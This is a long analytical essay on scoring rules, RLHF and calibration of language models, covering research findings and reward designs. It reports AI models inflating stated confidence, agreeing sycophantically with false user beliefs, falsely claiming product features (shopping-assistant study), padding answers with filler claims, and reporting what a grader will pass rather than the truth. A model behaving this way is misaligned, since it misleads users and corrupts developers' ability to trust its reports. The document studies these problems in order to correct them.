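### A bonus for sounding sure

Nothing in this objective makes an honest statement of confidence the best one. Suppose that raters know the truth and care about accuracy, but also like confident replies. The reward is then minus the Brier penalty plus a bonus of $\lambda q$, where $q$ is the stated confidence. A model with a credence of $p$ expects

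$$-(q-p)^2 - p(1-p) + \lambda q,$$

which is highest at $q = p + \lambda/2$, or at 1 if that is lower. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a model that is 60% sure does best to say 70%.

| Credence | Best report, $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.2$ | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the main example, an honest report of 60% earns −0.12 on average and a report of 70% earns −0.11. The difference is small, but it means that immodesty fails, because by the model's own credence another report has a higher expected score. Someone who valued her own beliefs by this measure could not settle on 0.6. She would expect 0.7 to be better, and once she had adopted 0.7 she would expect 0.8 to be better, and so on until she was certain. A language model trained on outcomes would instead stop at a report of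 70% if its claims kept turning out true 60% of the time.

The bonus also rewards incoherence. If a developer asks the same model about a claim and its negation in separate sessions, the model maximizes its reward by reporting 0.7 and 0.5, which sum to more than 1. These reports are accuracy-dominated because the honest reports, 0.6 and 0.4, have a total Brier penalty 0.02 lower whether the claim is true or false.

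Users don't know how large the bonus is, and it presumably varies with the raters and the subject. A user who did know could subtract 10 points from each report, but this would only partly undo the bonus, because a report of 100% could come from any credence of 0.9 or more.

There is good evidence that some reward models give a bonus for stated confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took replies from a standard test set for reward models and made two copies of each, identical except for an appended confidence score. The score was chosen at random from 7 to 10 out of 10 for one copy and from 0 to 3 for the other. The reward models consistently preferred the more confident copy, even when the test set marked the reply as the worse of its pair.

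### Sharper answers without new evidence

RLHF also changes how often a model gives each answer, even when the model never states a confidence. Suppose the starting model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the first has a reward higher by 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, training multiplies the odds by $e^{1/0.5} \approx 7.4$, from 1.5 to about 11. The probabilities become 0.92 and 0.08, although training has added no information about the question.

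If the first answer is right in 60% of such cases, the old probabilities were calibrated and had an average log penalty of 0.67, while the new ones have an average of 1.05. Yet the new model's sampled answers are right 58% of the time, compared with 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) for the old model. Accuracy can therefore rise while the probabilities become worse as credences.

A defender of RLHF could reply that the model's output probabilities are no longer credences after this training. On this view, a probability of 0.92 means only that the model gives that answer 92% of the time, and a speaker who usually gives her best answer isn't necessarily overconfident. That seems right, but it means developers can no longer read the model's confidence from these probabilities.

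The effect of a mistaken preference depends on the probability the model initially gave the favoured answer. If the raters favour the second answer by the same gap, its probability rises from 0.4 to 0.83. An answer that started at 0.01 would reach only 0.07.

### When is this Bayesian updating?

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the likelihood of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales. The RLHF optimum has the same form, with $\pi_0$ as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ in place of the likelihood. Korbak and colleagues argue that this Bayesian interpretation explains the KL penalty better than reinforcement learning does.

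The formula is exactly Bayesian updating if $\beta = 1$ and the reward is the log-likelihood of some evidence. Suppose exactly one of the two answers is right, and a witness who is right 73% of the time picks the first. The log-likelihoods differ by $\log(0.73/0.27) \approx 1$, so a model that gave the first answer a probability of 0.6 should raise it to 0.80. With $\beta = 0.5$, the model raises it to 0.92, which would be correct only if a second, equally reliable and independent witness had also picked the first answer.

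But a fitted reward is not a log-likelihood of this kind. A reward gap of 1 means that 73% of raters preferred the first answer, and the strength of that evidence depends on how they formed their opinions. If thousands of raters had checked independently, each with a 73% chance of being right, a majority that large would make the first answer practically certain. The same majority would be very weak evidence if the raters had all read the same mistaken article. The RLHF formula moves the model's probability for the first answer to 0.92 in both cases.

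Korbak and colleagues treat the assumption that the model is optimal for the reward as the "evidence", but this assumption is not a fact about the Great Wall or anything else the replies discuss. Suppose that 70% of writers say the Wall is visible from the Moon, and that raters approve of 80% of "yes" replies and 40% of "no" replies. If the reward is the logarithm of the approval rate and $\beta = 1$, the probability of "yes" rises to 0.56/(0.56 + 0.12), or about 0.82. This is the correct probability that a writer said "yes", given that a rater approved. The accuracy arguments for conditionalization support it only as a credence about writers and raters, not about the Wall.

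### What happens to calibration?

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) provided early evidence, showing that the model's calibration got worse during post-training while its factuality scores improved. Few developers have published such a comparison since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them. Most of the recent evidence therefore comes from open models.

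Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, ran more than 650 evaluations. For each question they sampled 50 answers, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all purely pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning first, but many models with further training were overconfident. Among three versions of Mistral-7B, the pretrained version and one fine-tuned on demonstrations, both trained with the log score, were better calibrated than one that had also gone through DPO.

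Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation relies on the log score. A model that is 70% confident on questions it gets right 60% of the time could reduce its log loss by lowering the probability of its top answers to them. They prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would reduce the loss. Pretraining should find these adjustments when they are easy to learn, but preference training doesn't minimize this loss, so it needn't find them. The theory doesn't imply that RLHF must damage calibration, and RLHF isn't the only possible cause of damage, since pretrained models also became poorly calibrated on mathematics when they reasoned step by step.

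*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found that DPO produced the worst calibration of the four methods it compared. At least some of the miscalibration is easy to correct. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used small pretrained models to adjust the confidence of post-trained models, which reduced calibration error from 21.2% to 7.0% for GPT-4o and from 25.2% to 5.4% for a Llama model trained on demonstrations and then with DPO.

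The results for stated confidence are less consistent. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary RLHF made calibration worse, but in their results for Llama-3-8B, calibration error fell in nine of twelve comparisons, often because accuracy rose. For Mistral-7B answering without reasoning, calibration error rose in five of six comparisons, each time by less than 0.02. A bias in the reward model therefore doesn't guarantee a large change in the trained model.

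Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tried to isolate the effect of rewarding sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. The experiment compared Qwen3-8B with no further training, a version trained on the correct answers to 3,000 trivia questions, and a version trained on the same questions with a user who suggested a wrong answer. The third version received 1 point for agreeing, −1 for contradicting the user and 0.2 for any other reply, plus up to 0.5 for words such as "definitely".

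On 1,000 multiple-choice questions from five subjects, the calibration errors were 0.097, 0.099 and 0.103 respectively. The sycophantic version had the highest error, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.38 against the untrained version and 0.41 against the other version). Accuracy hardly changed, at 55.6%, 53.9% and 54.9%. The experiment therefore doesn't demonstrate the collapse in the paper's title.

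It was also a weak test. Before training, the model corrected the user in two of three sampled conversations, so it had few chances to learn that agreement was rewarded. The test questions also included no user opinions, so a model that had learned to give in only when users stated a view could have stayed calibrated on them. Sahoo argues that some damage remained after a standard recalibration, since the sycophantic version still had an error of 0.042, against 0.037 for the version trained on correct answers. But the untrained version had an error of 0.060 after the same procedure.

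To prevent such damage, Sahoo suggests adding a calibration penalty to the reward, equal to the absolute difference between the model's confidence and 1 if the answer is correct or 0 if it is wrong. This absolute score is improper because a model that is 60% sure minimizes its expected penalty by claiming certainty, so the penalty would encourage overconfidence. Squaring the difference would remove this incentive.

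### Agreement and false claims

There is evidence that preference training changes what models say. Ethan Perez and colleagues described sycophancy as an effect of RLHF in 2022. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues later examined the preferences behind it and found that people were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, even when the analysis controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

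Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the formula for the optimum to show that RLHF makes agreement with a false belief more common exactly when the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is higher among the starting model's agreeing replies than among its correcting ones. If $\beta$ is large, so that training changes the model only slightly, comparing the average rewards of the two groups is enough. If $\beta$ is small, a few agreeing replies with exceptionally high rewards can decide the result.

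Researchers tested how often rewards favour agreement by collecting questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each one, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers chose the highest-scoring reply from a larger sample, agreement became more common on these questions and less common on the others. The same reward model can therefore reinforce some false beliefs and help to correct others. Overall, a model trained with RLHF was more sycophantic than the version it started from.

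*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied models trained with RLHF to satisfy users immediately. A model acted as a shopping assistant, and the researchers controlled what it knew about a feature the customer wanted. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed the cheapest product had the feature.

| What the assistant knew | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
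| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three situations were equally common, so the share of these claims that the assistant's information supported fell from 73% to 39%. The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it assigned to multiple-choice answers. These estimates changed much less than the claims did, and Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it. If so, RLHF had mainly widened the gap between the model's credences and its reports. But this conclusion depends on treating one kind of output, the multiple-choice answers, as the model's belief. The training also rewarded immediate satisfaction in a setting where customers could see only the price, so the results show how far preference training can go wrong rather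 than its typical effect.

### How much depends on the raters?

Developers can instruct raters to check facts and to put truthfulness ahead of tone. If raters follow these instructions, the reward will track the truth more closely. The improvement in GPT-4's factuality is consistent with this defence of preference training, although post-training can include more than RLHF.

The defence depends on how many errors raters catch. Suppose that a rater values a right answer at 1, "I don't know" at 0 and a wrong answer at −3, but catches only a share $c$ of the errors and treats the rest as right. An answer with a probability $p$ of being right then has an expected value of

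$$p + (1-p)\big[(1-c) - 3c\big] = 1 - 4c(1-p).$$

If the rater catches every error, the model does better by abstaining whenever its confidence is below 75%. That threshold falls to 50% if she catches half of the errors, and if she catches a quarter or fewer, the model never does better by abstaining. Raters can therefore reward guessing even if they dislike errors and don't prefer confident answers. They are also likely to miss errors most often when the facts are obscure, which is where an incentive to abstain matters most.

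Better instructions won't remove all disagreement about which reply is best. In two early RLHF projects that Korbak and colleagues cite, raters agreed on only 68% and 72% of comparisons. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that a reward favours agreement with the prompt most when the person who wrote it also judges the replies, because that person holds the misconceptions it expresses. A developer could test this by having different people judge the same replies.

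Training on human preferences can also be defended because people want more from a reply than accuracy. A true statement can be irrelevant or needlessly cruel, and accuracy measures don't account for tact. Developers have good reason to reward qualities like relevance and tact, and doing so need not encourage false confidence. If a bonus for kindness or clear writing doesn't depend on the stated confidence, adding it to a Brier reward leaves the best report at $q = p$. The bonus may still change which answer the model gives, but it creates no incentive to misstate confidence in that answer. That incentive arises when raters treat confidence itself as a sign of quality.

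### Is the model indifferent to truth?

DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, argues more broadly that RLHF produces what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which is speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. Frankfurt distinguished this from lying, because liars have to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. DeVilling's argument is that raters reward fluency, helpfulness and tone, so truth "carries no gradient" in the training signal. Because the argument is about what gets rewarded, it doesn't require a model to have beliefs or intentions.

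As a general claim about RLHF, this is too strong. Truth has no influence on the reward only if raters respond the same way to true and false replies. The reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested favoured correcting the user on most questions, and even the shopping assistant claimed a feature more often when the product had it. A more defensible claim is that truth influences the reward only to the extent that raters notice and care about it. DeVilling's conceptual argument and illustrative conversations can't establish how large that influence is.

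The paper's distinction between calibration and humility is more useful. Suppose a model is internally 70% confident in each of 50 answers and gets 35 right, but states them all without hedging. Its internal confidence is perfectly calibrated, but users have no warning about the 15 errors. DeVilling concludes that calibration measures and the Brier score assess the wrong thing. That is true if developers apply them only to internal probabilities. But if an unhedged answer counts as a report of 100%, the average Brier penalty is 0.30, compared with 0.21 for saying "70%" each time, so the score does detect the mismatch.

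DeVilling instead proposes dividing the average confidence a model expresses by the average support its evidence provides, with a target ratio of about 1. DeVilling acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to measure that support. Even if someone did, the ratio would be a poor target, because a model could state a claim with support of 0.9 at 30% confidence and a claim with support of 0.3 at 90% confidence, and the averages would still match. Under a strictly proper score, a model worsens its expected score by misreporting its confidence in either claim.

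DeVilling also wants to penalise overconfident claims that happen to be right. A proper score doesn't penalise each such claim, since a true claim made with certainty gets a Brier penalty of zero. It still discourages overconfidence, because some overconfident claims turn out to be false. This seems an advantage in training, because the grader only has to check whether the claim was true, not how much evidence the model had for it.

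### Correcting the reward

Some methods keep human preferences as the reward but try to remove particular biases. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty when a reply agrees with a user's false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making such agreement more common, and prove that, of all the models that meet this condition, the resulting one is closest to the model ordinary RLHF would produce. But to apply the penalty, a developer has to know which beliefs are false and recognise agreement even when it is only implied. The penalty also only prevents an increase, so if the starting model agreed with a false belief 40% of the time and ordinary RLHF would have raised that rate, the corrected model still agrees 40% of the time.

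Leng and colleagues correct the bias toward stated confidence in two ways. One is to give the reward model extra training on copies of the same reply with high and low confidence. It learns to prefer high confidence for replies that raters chose and low confidence for replies that they rejected. The other removes the stated confidence before the reward model scores the reply, then adds

$$2\,(\hat r - \bar r)\,(q - \tfrac12),$$

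where $\hat r$ is the reward without the stated confidence and $\bar r$ is a running average of such rewards. High confidence therefore adds to the reward of a better-than-average reply and reduces the reward of a worse one.

The improvement varied widely. When Llama-3-8B answered school mathematics problems without reasoning, calibration error was 0.88 with ordinary RLHF and 0.80 with the adjusted reward. On CommonsenseQA, the error was 0.17 with ordinary RLHF, 0.12 with the retrained reward model and 0.05 with the adjusted reward, while accuracy was about 76% or 77% in each case. But right answers there got higher confidence than wrong ones in about 58% of comparisons under both ordinary RLHF and the adjusted reward, so the adjustment improved the overall level of confidence without making it more useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

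The adjusted reward isn't proper either, because the added term is linear in $q$. A model maximizes its expected reward by claiming 100% confidence when it expects its reply to score above average, and 0% when it expects a below-average score. Removing the confidence before rating the reply is still a good idea, since it prevents the reward model from rewarding confidence directly. On questions with an answer key, a developer could keep that step and replace the linear term with a Brier penalty. For any given answer, the model's best report would then be its credence that the answer is right. Without a key, the developer could score the stated confidence against raters' approval, but the best report would then be the probability that raters approve.

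## What should be scored when the model chooses what to say?

The dominance theorem compares credences in a fixed list of propositions, and RLCR and similar rewards score one answer to one question. A model that writes a short biography also has to decide which facts to mention. That decision depends on how the developer adds up the scores of the individual claims.

Philosophers ran into the same problem within epistemic utility theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of the person with a credence of 0.6 in both X and not-X. Credences of 0.5 in each dominate hers, but a credence of 0.5 in X and no opinion about not-X dominates those in turn. Averaging the penalties instead of adding them removes the advantage of having fewer opinions. But then a single credence of 1 in a tautology, such as "X or not X", dominates all the others.

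| Credences | Total Brier penalty | Average Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 in X, 0.6 in not-X | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 in X, 0.5 in not-X | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 in X only | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 in "X or not X" only | 0 | 0 |

*Epistemic Expansions* (Carr 2015) began the study of such comparisons. If we add up penalties, having no opinion scores as well as perfect accuracy, so the best policy is to have no opinion about anything uncertain. If we average them, a person's score can get worse when she learns something. Suppose she has a credence of 0.8 in a truth and 0.2 in its negation, then considers a new question and assigns 0.6 to the true answer and 0.4 to its negation. Her average penalty rises from 0.04 to 0.10, although she now leans the right way on two questions instead of one.

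A third option is to reward closeness to the truth, for example with 1 minus the penalty for each credence. Almost any new opinion then raises the total. Even someone who becomes certain of both a claim and its negation gains a point. Talbot, in *Repugnant Accuracy*, calls the result the epistemic repugnant conclusion, after Derek Parfit's argument that a large enough population of people with barely decent lives would be better than a smaller, flourishing one. By this measure, enough faint hunches about whether particles occupy arbitrary points in space would be better than certainty about all human wisdom. If a credence of 0.5 is worth nothing and certainty in a truth is worth 0.25, 251 credences of 0.501 in truths outweigh certainty in one truth. Pettigrew has proved that no way of comparing such sets of credences meets every condition one might want, a result much like the impossibility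 results in population ethics.

Carr also considers treating a missing opinion like the least opinionated credence, so that a new opinion adds value only if it does better than chance. How much it adds depends on the baseline used for chance. A model that knows nothing about someone's birthday can still say with 99.7% confidence that it isn't 3 July. That forecast is excellent against a baseline of 50% but worth nothing against one of 364/365. Carr concedes that there may be no objective way to choose the baseline.

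Changing the scoring formula won't fully restore immodesty. *Generalized Immodesty Principles in Epistemic Utility Theory* (Pérez Carballo, 2023) shows that no reasonable measure guarantees that a coherent believer will regard her credences as better than all alternatives, including credences about other propositions. This holds even for measures that value things besides accuracy. Under the Brier score, for example, a forecaster who can choose her questions expects to do better by dropping the uncertain ones. This is less of a problem for a developer, who needs the model to state honest confidence in the claims it makes and to have a good reason for leaving claims out, but doesn't need it to consider its choice of topics ideal.

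### Three claims in a biography

Suppose a model writing a biography can include three claims: where the subject was born (95% sure), where she studied (80%) and who first employed her (60%). The table shows the expected results if the model states its honest confidence in each claim. In the last column, a true claim earns 1 point and a false one loses 3, so a claim is worth stating only if the model is more than 75% sure of it.

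| Claims included | Share true | Total Brier penalty | Average Brier penalty | Right 1, wrong −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| Birthplace | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Birthplace, university | 87.5% | 0.21 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| All three | 78% | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

The model gets the lowest total penalty by writing nothing, and the highest average accuracy, by either measure, by stating only the birthplace. Under the points scheme, it does best by stating the first two claims, whose expected values are 0.8 and 0.2, and omitting the third, whose expected value is −0.6.

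The point for a true claim makes the difference, and accuracy can't determine how large it should be. Damani and colleagues prove part of their theorem for a general reward, which pays $\lambda$ for a correct answer and subtracts a proper penalty. For any $\lambda$, the best confidence to state is the honest one. With the Brier penalty, an honest claim then has an expected value of

$$\lambda p - p(1-p) = p\,\big(p - (1-\lambda)\big),$$

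which is positive when $p$ is above $1-\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$, which is RLCR, the model should include all three claims. At 0.25 it should include two, and at 0.1 only the birthplace. The proper score determines what confidence to attach to each claim, while $\lambda$ determines which claims to make. The developer has to choose $\lambda$ by asking how much readers gain from another true claim.

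That gain also differs between claims. Talbot answers the repugnant conclusion by arguing that accurate opinions on boring topics have no value, or infinitely less than opinions on interesting ones. This weakens the dominance argument, because if opinions about dust motes are worth nothing, credences of 0.6 in both a claim about dust motes and its negation are no worse than coherent ones. Talbot concludes that we can't use accuracy to show that everyone's credences should all be coherent. This matters little for a developer, since it affects only topics that nobody cares about.

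### Importance and near misses

A score stays strictly proper when some questions get more weight than others, provided that every weight is positive and doesn't depend on the answer. Levinstein (2018) argues in *An objection of varying importance to epistemic utility theory* that importance often does depend on how the world turns out. For example, facts about a person's well-being matter much more to someone who has met and fallen in love with that person than they would if the two had never met.

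Suppose that accuracy about whether a patient has a tumour counts four times as much if she has one. Someone with a credence of $p$ then minimises her expected Brier penalty by reporting

$$q = \frac{4p}{4p + (1-p)},$$

so a credence of 20% leads to a report of 50%. The score is no longer proper, and Levinstein shows that the dominance argument fails too. He thinks epistemic utility theory has no good way out.

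Developers seem to have a reason to leave the harm of an error out of the score, because users can account for it when they decide what to do. If missing a tumour is four times as bad as an unnecessary scan, the patient should have the scan when the chance of a tumour is above 20%, and an honest probability lets her apply that rule. If the model has already inflated its probability to reflect the harm of a missed tumour, she counts that harm twice and has the scan whenever the model's credence is above about 6%. Developers could cause this distortion by accident if they weighted each error by the harm that followed.

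Graham Oddie objects that accuracy measures ignore how close a false answer is to the truth. The flag of Suriname has one star. Suppose Ann is certain it has two, while Ben gives 50% to two and 50% to three. Ann seems closer to the truth, but her total Brier penalty is 2, higher than Ben's 1.5. Oddie argues that nearly all the usual measures give Ben the better score, and that the exceptions fail to reward closeness to the truth in other cases.

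Jeffrey Dunn and Miriam Schoenfield have both replied to Oddie. One possible reply keeps the Brier score and changes the propositions. If the list contains "at most one star" and "at most two stars", Ann's penalty is 1 and Ben's is 1.25. Honest credences still have the lowest expected penalty. This works well for quantities and dates. For example, a grader that marks a birth year of 1950 as wrong when the right year is 1949 could also give credit for being within five years. How to score a biography that names the wrong university is less clear, because universities have no natural order. So this objection, too, depends on which propositions the developer chooses to score.

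### Rewards for each claim in a long answer

Recent training methods for long answers have to make these choices explicitly. Typically, a program splits the answer into claims and checks each one. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) uses the reward

$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda\log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbf{1}[\text{better than a reference answer}],$$

where $T$ is the number of claims and $F$ the number that the checker finds to be factual. The logarithm rewards detail, with diminishing returns. The last term adds $\mu$ if a language model judges the answer better than one from the original model, with relevance among the criteria.

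Even the 1 in the denominator, which prevents division by zero, affects what the model should say. For the three-claim biography, the expected value of the first term is 0.475 with one claim, 0.583 with two and 0.588 with all three. It is therefore highest with three claims, though only narrowly, whereas the expected value of ordinary precision, $F/T$, is highest with one.

The first two terms also reward padding. If an answer has ten claims and nine are factual, adding ten true but irrelevant claims raises the first term from 0.82 to 0.90 and the logarithm from 2.3 to 3.0. Only the comparison with the reference answer might discourage this.

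*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found this kind of padding in about two fifths of the long answers from every method that answers at length. It calls these true but irrelevant statements "filler claims". The FactGRPO reward rose with the number of filler claims because its factuality term outweighed its relevance term. When the researchers scored every method's answers with every method's reward, adjusted for length, the rewards disagreed with one another and with standard benchmarks. They gave credit for length, format or brevity instead of the factuality that the benchmarks measure.

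A stricter approach penalises an answer for any factual error. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses such a reward as a baseline, alongside one based on the share of true claims. If the three claims in the biography are independent, the chance of an error-free answer falls from 95% with one claim to 76% with two and 46% with three. On their own, both rewards therefore favour short answers, but the baselines also include the usual KL penalty for moving far from the original model, which may limit how much the model leaves out.

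*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) comes closer to the points scheme. Its reward adds up $z_k - \epsilon$ over the claims, where $z_k$ is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and $\epsilon$ is a fixed penalty per claim. Making a claim raises the expected reward if its chance of being true is above $\epsilon$. At $\epsilon = 0.75$, a true claim adds 0.25 and a false one subtracts 0.75, which is the "right 1, wrong −3" scheme divided by four. To discourage padding, an answer gets −1 if it falls below set standards of relevance, verifiability or faithfulness. The model also states its confidence in each claim, which it learns to do at an earlier stage. The factuality reward then applies only to the words of the claims, so that it doesn't disturb the stated confidence.

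All these rewards score only what the answer contains, but *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also accounts for relevant facts the answer omits. Its ideal objective combines precision with recall, the share of all relevant and correct facts that the answer includes. In practice, training uses a checklist of facts prepared in advance. If the checklist for the biography has five facts and the model states only the birthplace, its precision may be perfect, but its recall is 20%.

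### Scoring the reader's forecasts

Band, Li and colleagues (2024) use an earlier method in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. They apply a proper score to the forecasts that people make after reading the text, rather than to the claims in it. They call a model linguistically calibrated if its text enables readers to make calibrated forecasts about related questions.

This restores the fixed list that the accuracy arguments require. The model chooses the words, but the developer's questions determine which information is valuable. Suppose a reader wants to know who first employed the subject of the biography, and there are ten possible employers. If the text doesn't mention it, she gives each a probability of 10%, and her log penalty is 2.30. If the text names one employer with an honest confidence of 60% and she spreads the rest evenly, her expected penalty is 1.55. The claim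 omitted under the points scheme is therefore worth including, as long as the model says how sure it is.

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, in two steps. First, they sampled several paragraphs on each topic, had a stronger model combine them into one with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared, and trained Llama to write such paragraphs directly. Second, they had Llama write paragraphs about the topics of TriviaQA questions. A simulated reader used each paragraph to forecast the answer to the question, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the correct answer.

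The table compares this model with one trained by reinforcement learning to write paragraphs that contain the right answer. The researchers told readers to ignore what they already knew. SciQ contains science questions, and BioASQ contains biomedical ones. For biographies, the researchers checked each claim instead of asking readers for forecasts.

| Test | Accuracy, trained for correctness | Accuracy, linguistic calibration | Calibration error, trained for correctness | Calibration error, linguistic calibration |
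|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, simulated readers | 63.3% | 64.7% | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| TriviaQA, human readers | 59.6% | 60.1% | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| SciQ, simulated readers | 56.1% | 56.9% | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| BioASQ, simulated readers | 38.0% | 38.9% | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Biographies | 39.9% | 46.8% | 0.60 | 0.27 |

The comparison makes the calibration gain look larger than it is, because the rival model wasn't trained to express doubt. Readers took its claims as near certain, so its calibration error is almost exactly the share of its answers that were wrong. A better test of the proper score is how much it improved on the first training step alone. With simulated readers on TriviaQA, it reduced calibration error from 0.17 to 0.11 and raised accuracy from 61.0% to 64.7%. Results with human readers were similar, which suggests that the model had not merely learned to exploit the simulated ones.

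The biography test goes back to counting claims, which can reward vagueness. After only the first step, the model was already more accurate than the comparison model, and Band and colleagues attribute this to its claims being less precise. In a sample biography of Rory Byrne, a designer of racing cars, the only thing the model called certain was that he had a profound impact on Formula 1. A claim-by-claim score gives this claim full credit, though the claim would hardly help a reader say which teams he worked for.

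Scoring the reader also has a drawback, because the reward depends on how people interpret the text. If readers treat "80%" as 70%, a model that is 80% sure gets more reward by stating a higher number. Band and colleagues note that many of their model's confidence statements were fairly unambiguous, such as percentages, and that vaguer phrases need further study.

### Omissions and misleading truths

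A biography can mislead without containing a false claim. Suppose it says that a scientist won a major prize in 2010 but leaves out that the committee withdrew it after finding that she had invented her data. The claim about the prize is true, so it gets a full point. The omission doesn't lower the score, because the program checks only the claims the biography makes.

Scoring readers' forecasts can reveal the problem. Someone who reads only about the award might be 95% sure that the scientist still holds the prize, which gives her a log penalty of 3.0. If the biography hadn't mentioned the prize and she had answered 50%, her penalty would have been 0.69. The model therefore scores worse for the true statement than it would for silence, and it would score best for a full account.

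This works only if the developer asks about the withdrawal. Band and colleagues derived each training prompt from a single trivia question, so the reward did not depend on anything else the paragraph left out or implied. A checklist of facts has the same weakness, since it can detect only the omissions its author thought of. Developers might do better to give another model the sources and have it write questions that a reader of the biography would probably get wrong. The score would then depend on what the text leads people to believe, but the question writer would need to know more about the subject than the biography reveals.

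## Does rewarding accurate reports produce honest ones?

A strictly proper score makes honesty the best policy for an agent if its score depends on the truth and a good score is all it wants. A language model may meet neither condition. The people and programs that grade its claims make mistakes, and training may teach it to pursue something other than what its developers meant to reward.

### When the grader makes mistakes

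Suppose a grader passes 95% of true claims and 30% of false ones, and a developer applies the Brier score to the grader's verdicts. If a model has a credence of 0.2 in a claim, the probability that the grader will pass it is

$$0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.30 = 0.43.$$

The model's best report is therefore 0.43, more than twice its credence. The score rewards the model for reporting its probability that the grader will mark the claim as true, rather than its probability that the claim is true. In general, if a grader marks as true a share $a$ of true claims and a share $b$ of false ones, a model with credence $p$ does best to report $b + (a-b)p$.

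| Credence | Grader passes 95% of true claims, 30% of false | 95% of true, 90% of false | 80% of true, 20% of false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.32 |
| 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

A developer who knows the grader's error rates can correct for them. With the first grader, the developer could convert each stated confidence $q$ into $0.30 + 0.65q$ and score that number instead, so that the model's best report is its credence again. But the incentive is weaker, because the penalty for a misreport is now only $0.65^2$, or about 42%, of what it would be with a perfect grader. If the grader passes 90% of false claims, the penalty falls to 0.25% of that amount.

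The correction also assumes the error rates are the same for every claim. Suppose the grader passes 90% of popular misconceptions but only 20% of other falsehoods. A correction based on the average error rate would still reward the model for overstating its confidence in misconceptions, and the model may be better than the developer at recognising them.

### Truthful answers and honest answers

The problem is worse when developers want to know something they can't check at all. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study this case with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of the facts in a situation, an agent's decision and its reward. Arrows show what causes what and what the agent can observe. In one example, an AI answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers can check an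 answer about rainfall, but nobody recorded whether the sun was shining. The sunshine is "latent" for them, so the reward can't depend on it directly.

Friedl and colleagues separate truthfulness from honesty by using two models of the world. The first, $M^*$, describes how things really are, and the second, $M^A$, describes what the agent believes. An answer $y$ to a question about $Y$ is truthful if $Y = y$. It is honest if no other answer is more probable by the agent's own lights, given what it observes:

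$$\Pr\nolimits_{M^A}(Y = y \mid \text{observations}) \;\ge\; \Pr\nolimits_{M^A}(Y = \hat y \mid \text{observations}) \quad \text{for every } \hat y.$$

An honest football referee can fail to be truthful either because he lacks correct information or because he has it but misjudges its reliability. In the first case, he trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time and repeats a call that happens to be wrong. In the second, his linesmen are always right, but he believes that someone has bribed them, so he ignores a correct call.

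This definition of honesty is weaker than the one a proper score enforces, because it concerns only the agent's best guess. A model that assigns a probability of 1/365 to every date for a stranger's birthday could name any date and count as honest. Friedl and colleagues chose the definition because language models mostly make plain assertions, and they acknowledge that a question about credences would need a different one. They also cite a theorem by Claudio Heinrich that, for continuous quantities, no scoring rule can elicit the most probable value. When the list of possible answers is finite, an ordinary binary reward elicits the most probable one.

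They prove (Theorem 4.1) that if an agent is in a position to guess the answer correctly and is capable enough, its honest policies are exactly its truthful ones. The proof builds on Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt's result that an agent whose decisions are close to optimal under every change in its environment must have a nearly correct causal model of that environment. Once the model is accurate enough, the agent gives the true answer a probability above one half, so its best guess is right.

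A proof in the paper's appendix shows that the condition about guessing holds only if the agent's observations rule out every answer but one. The theorem therefore covers only questions that the available evidence settles, so it doesn't apply to tomorrow's weather or to a diagnosis that the test results make only 80% likely.

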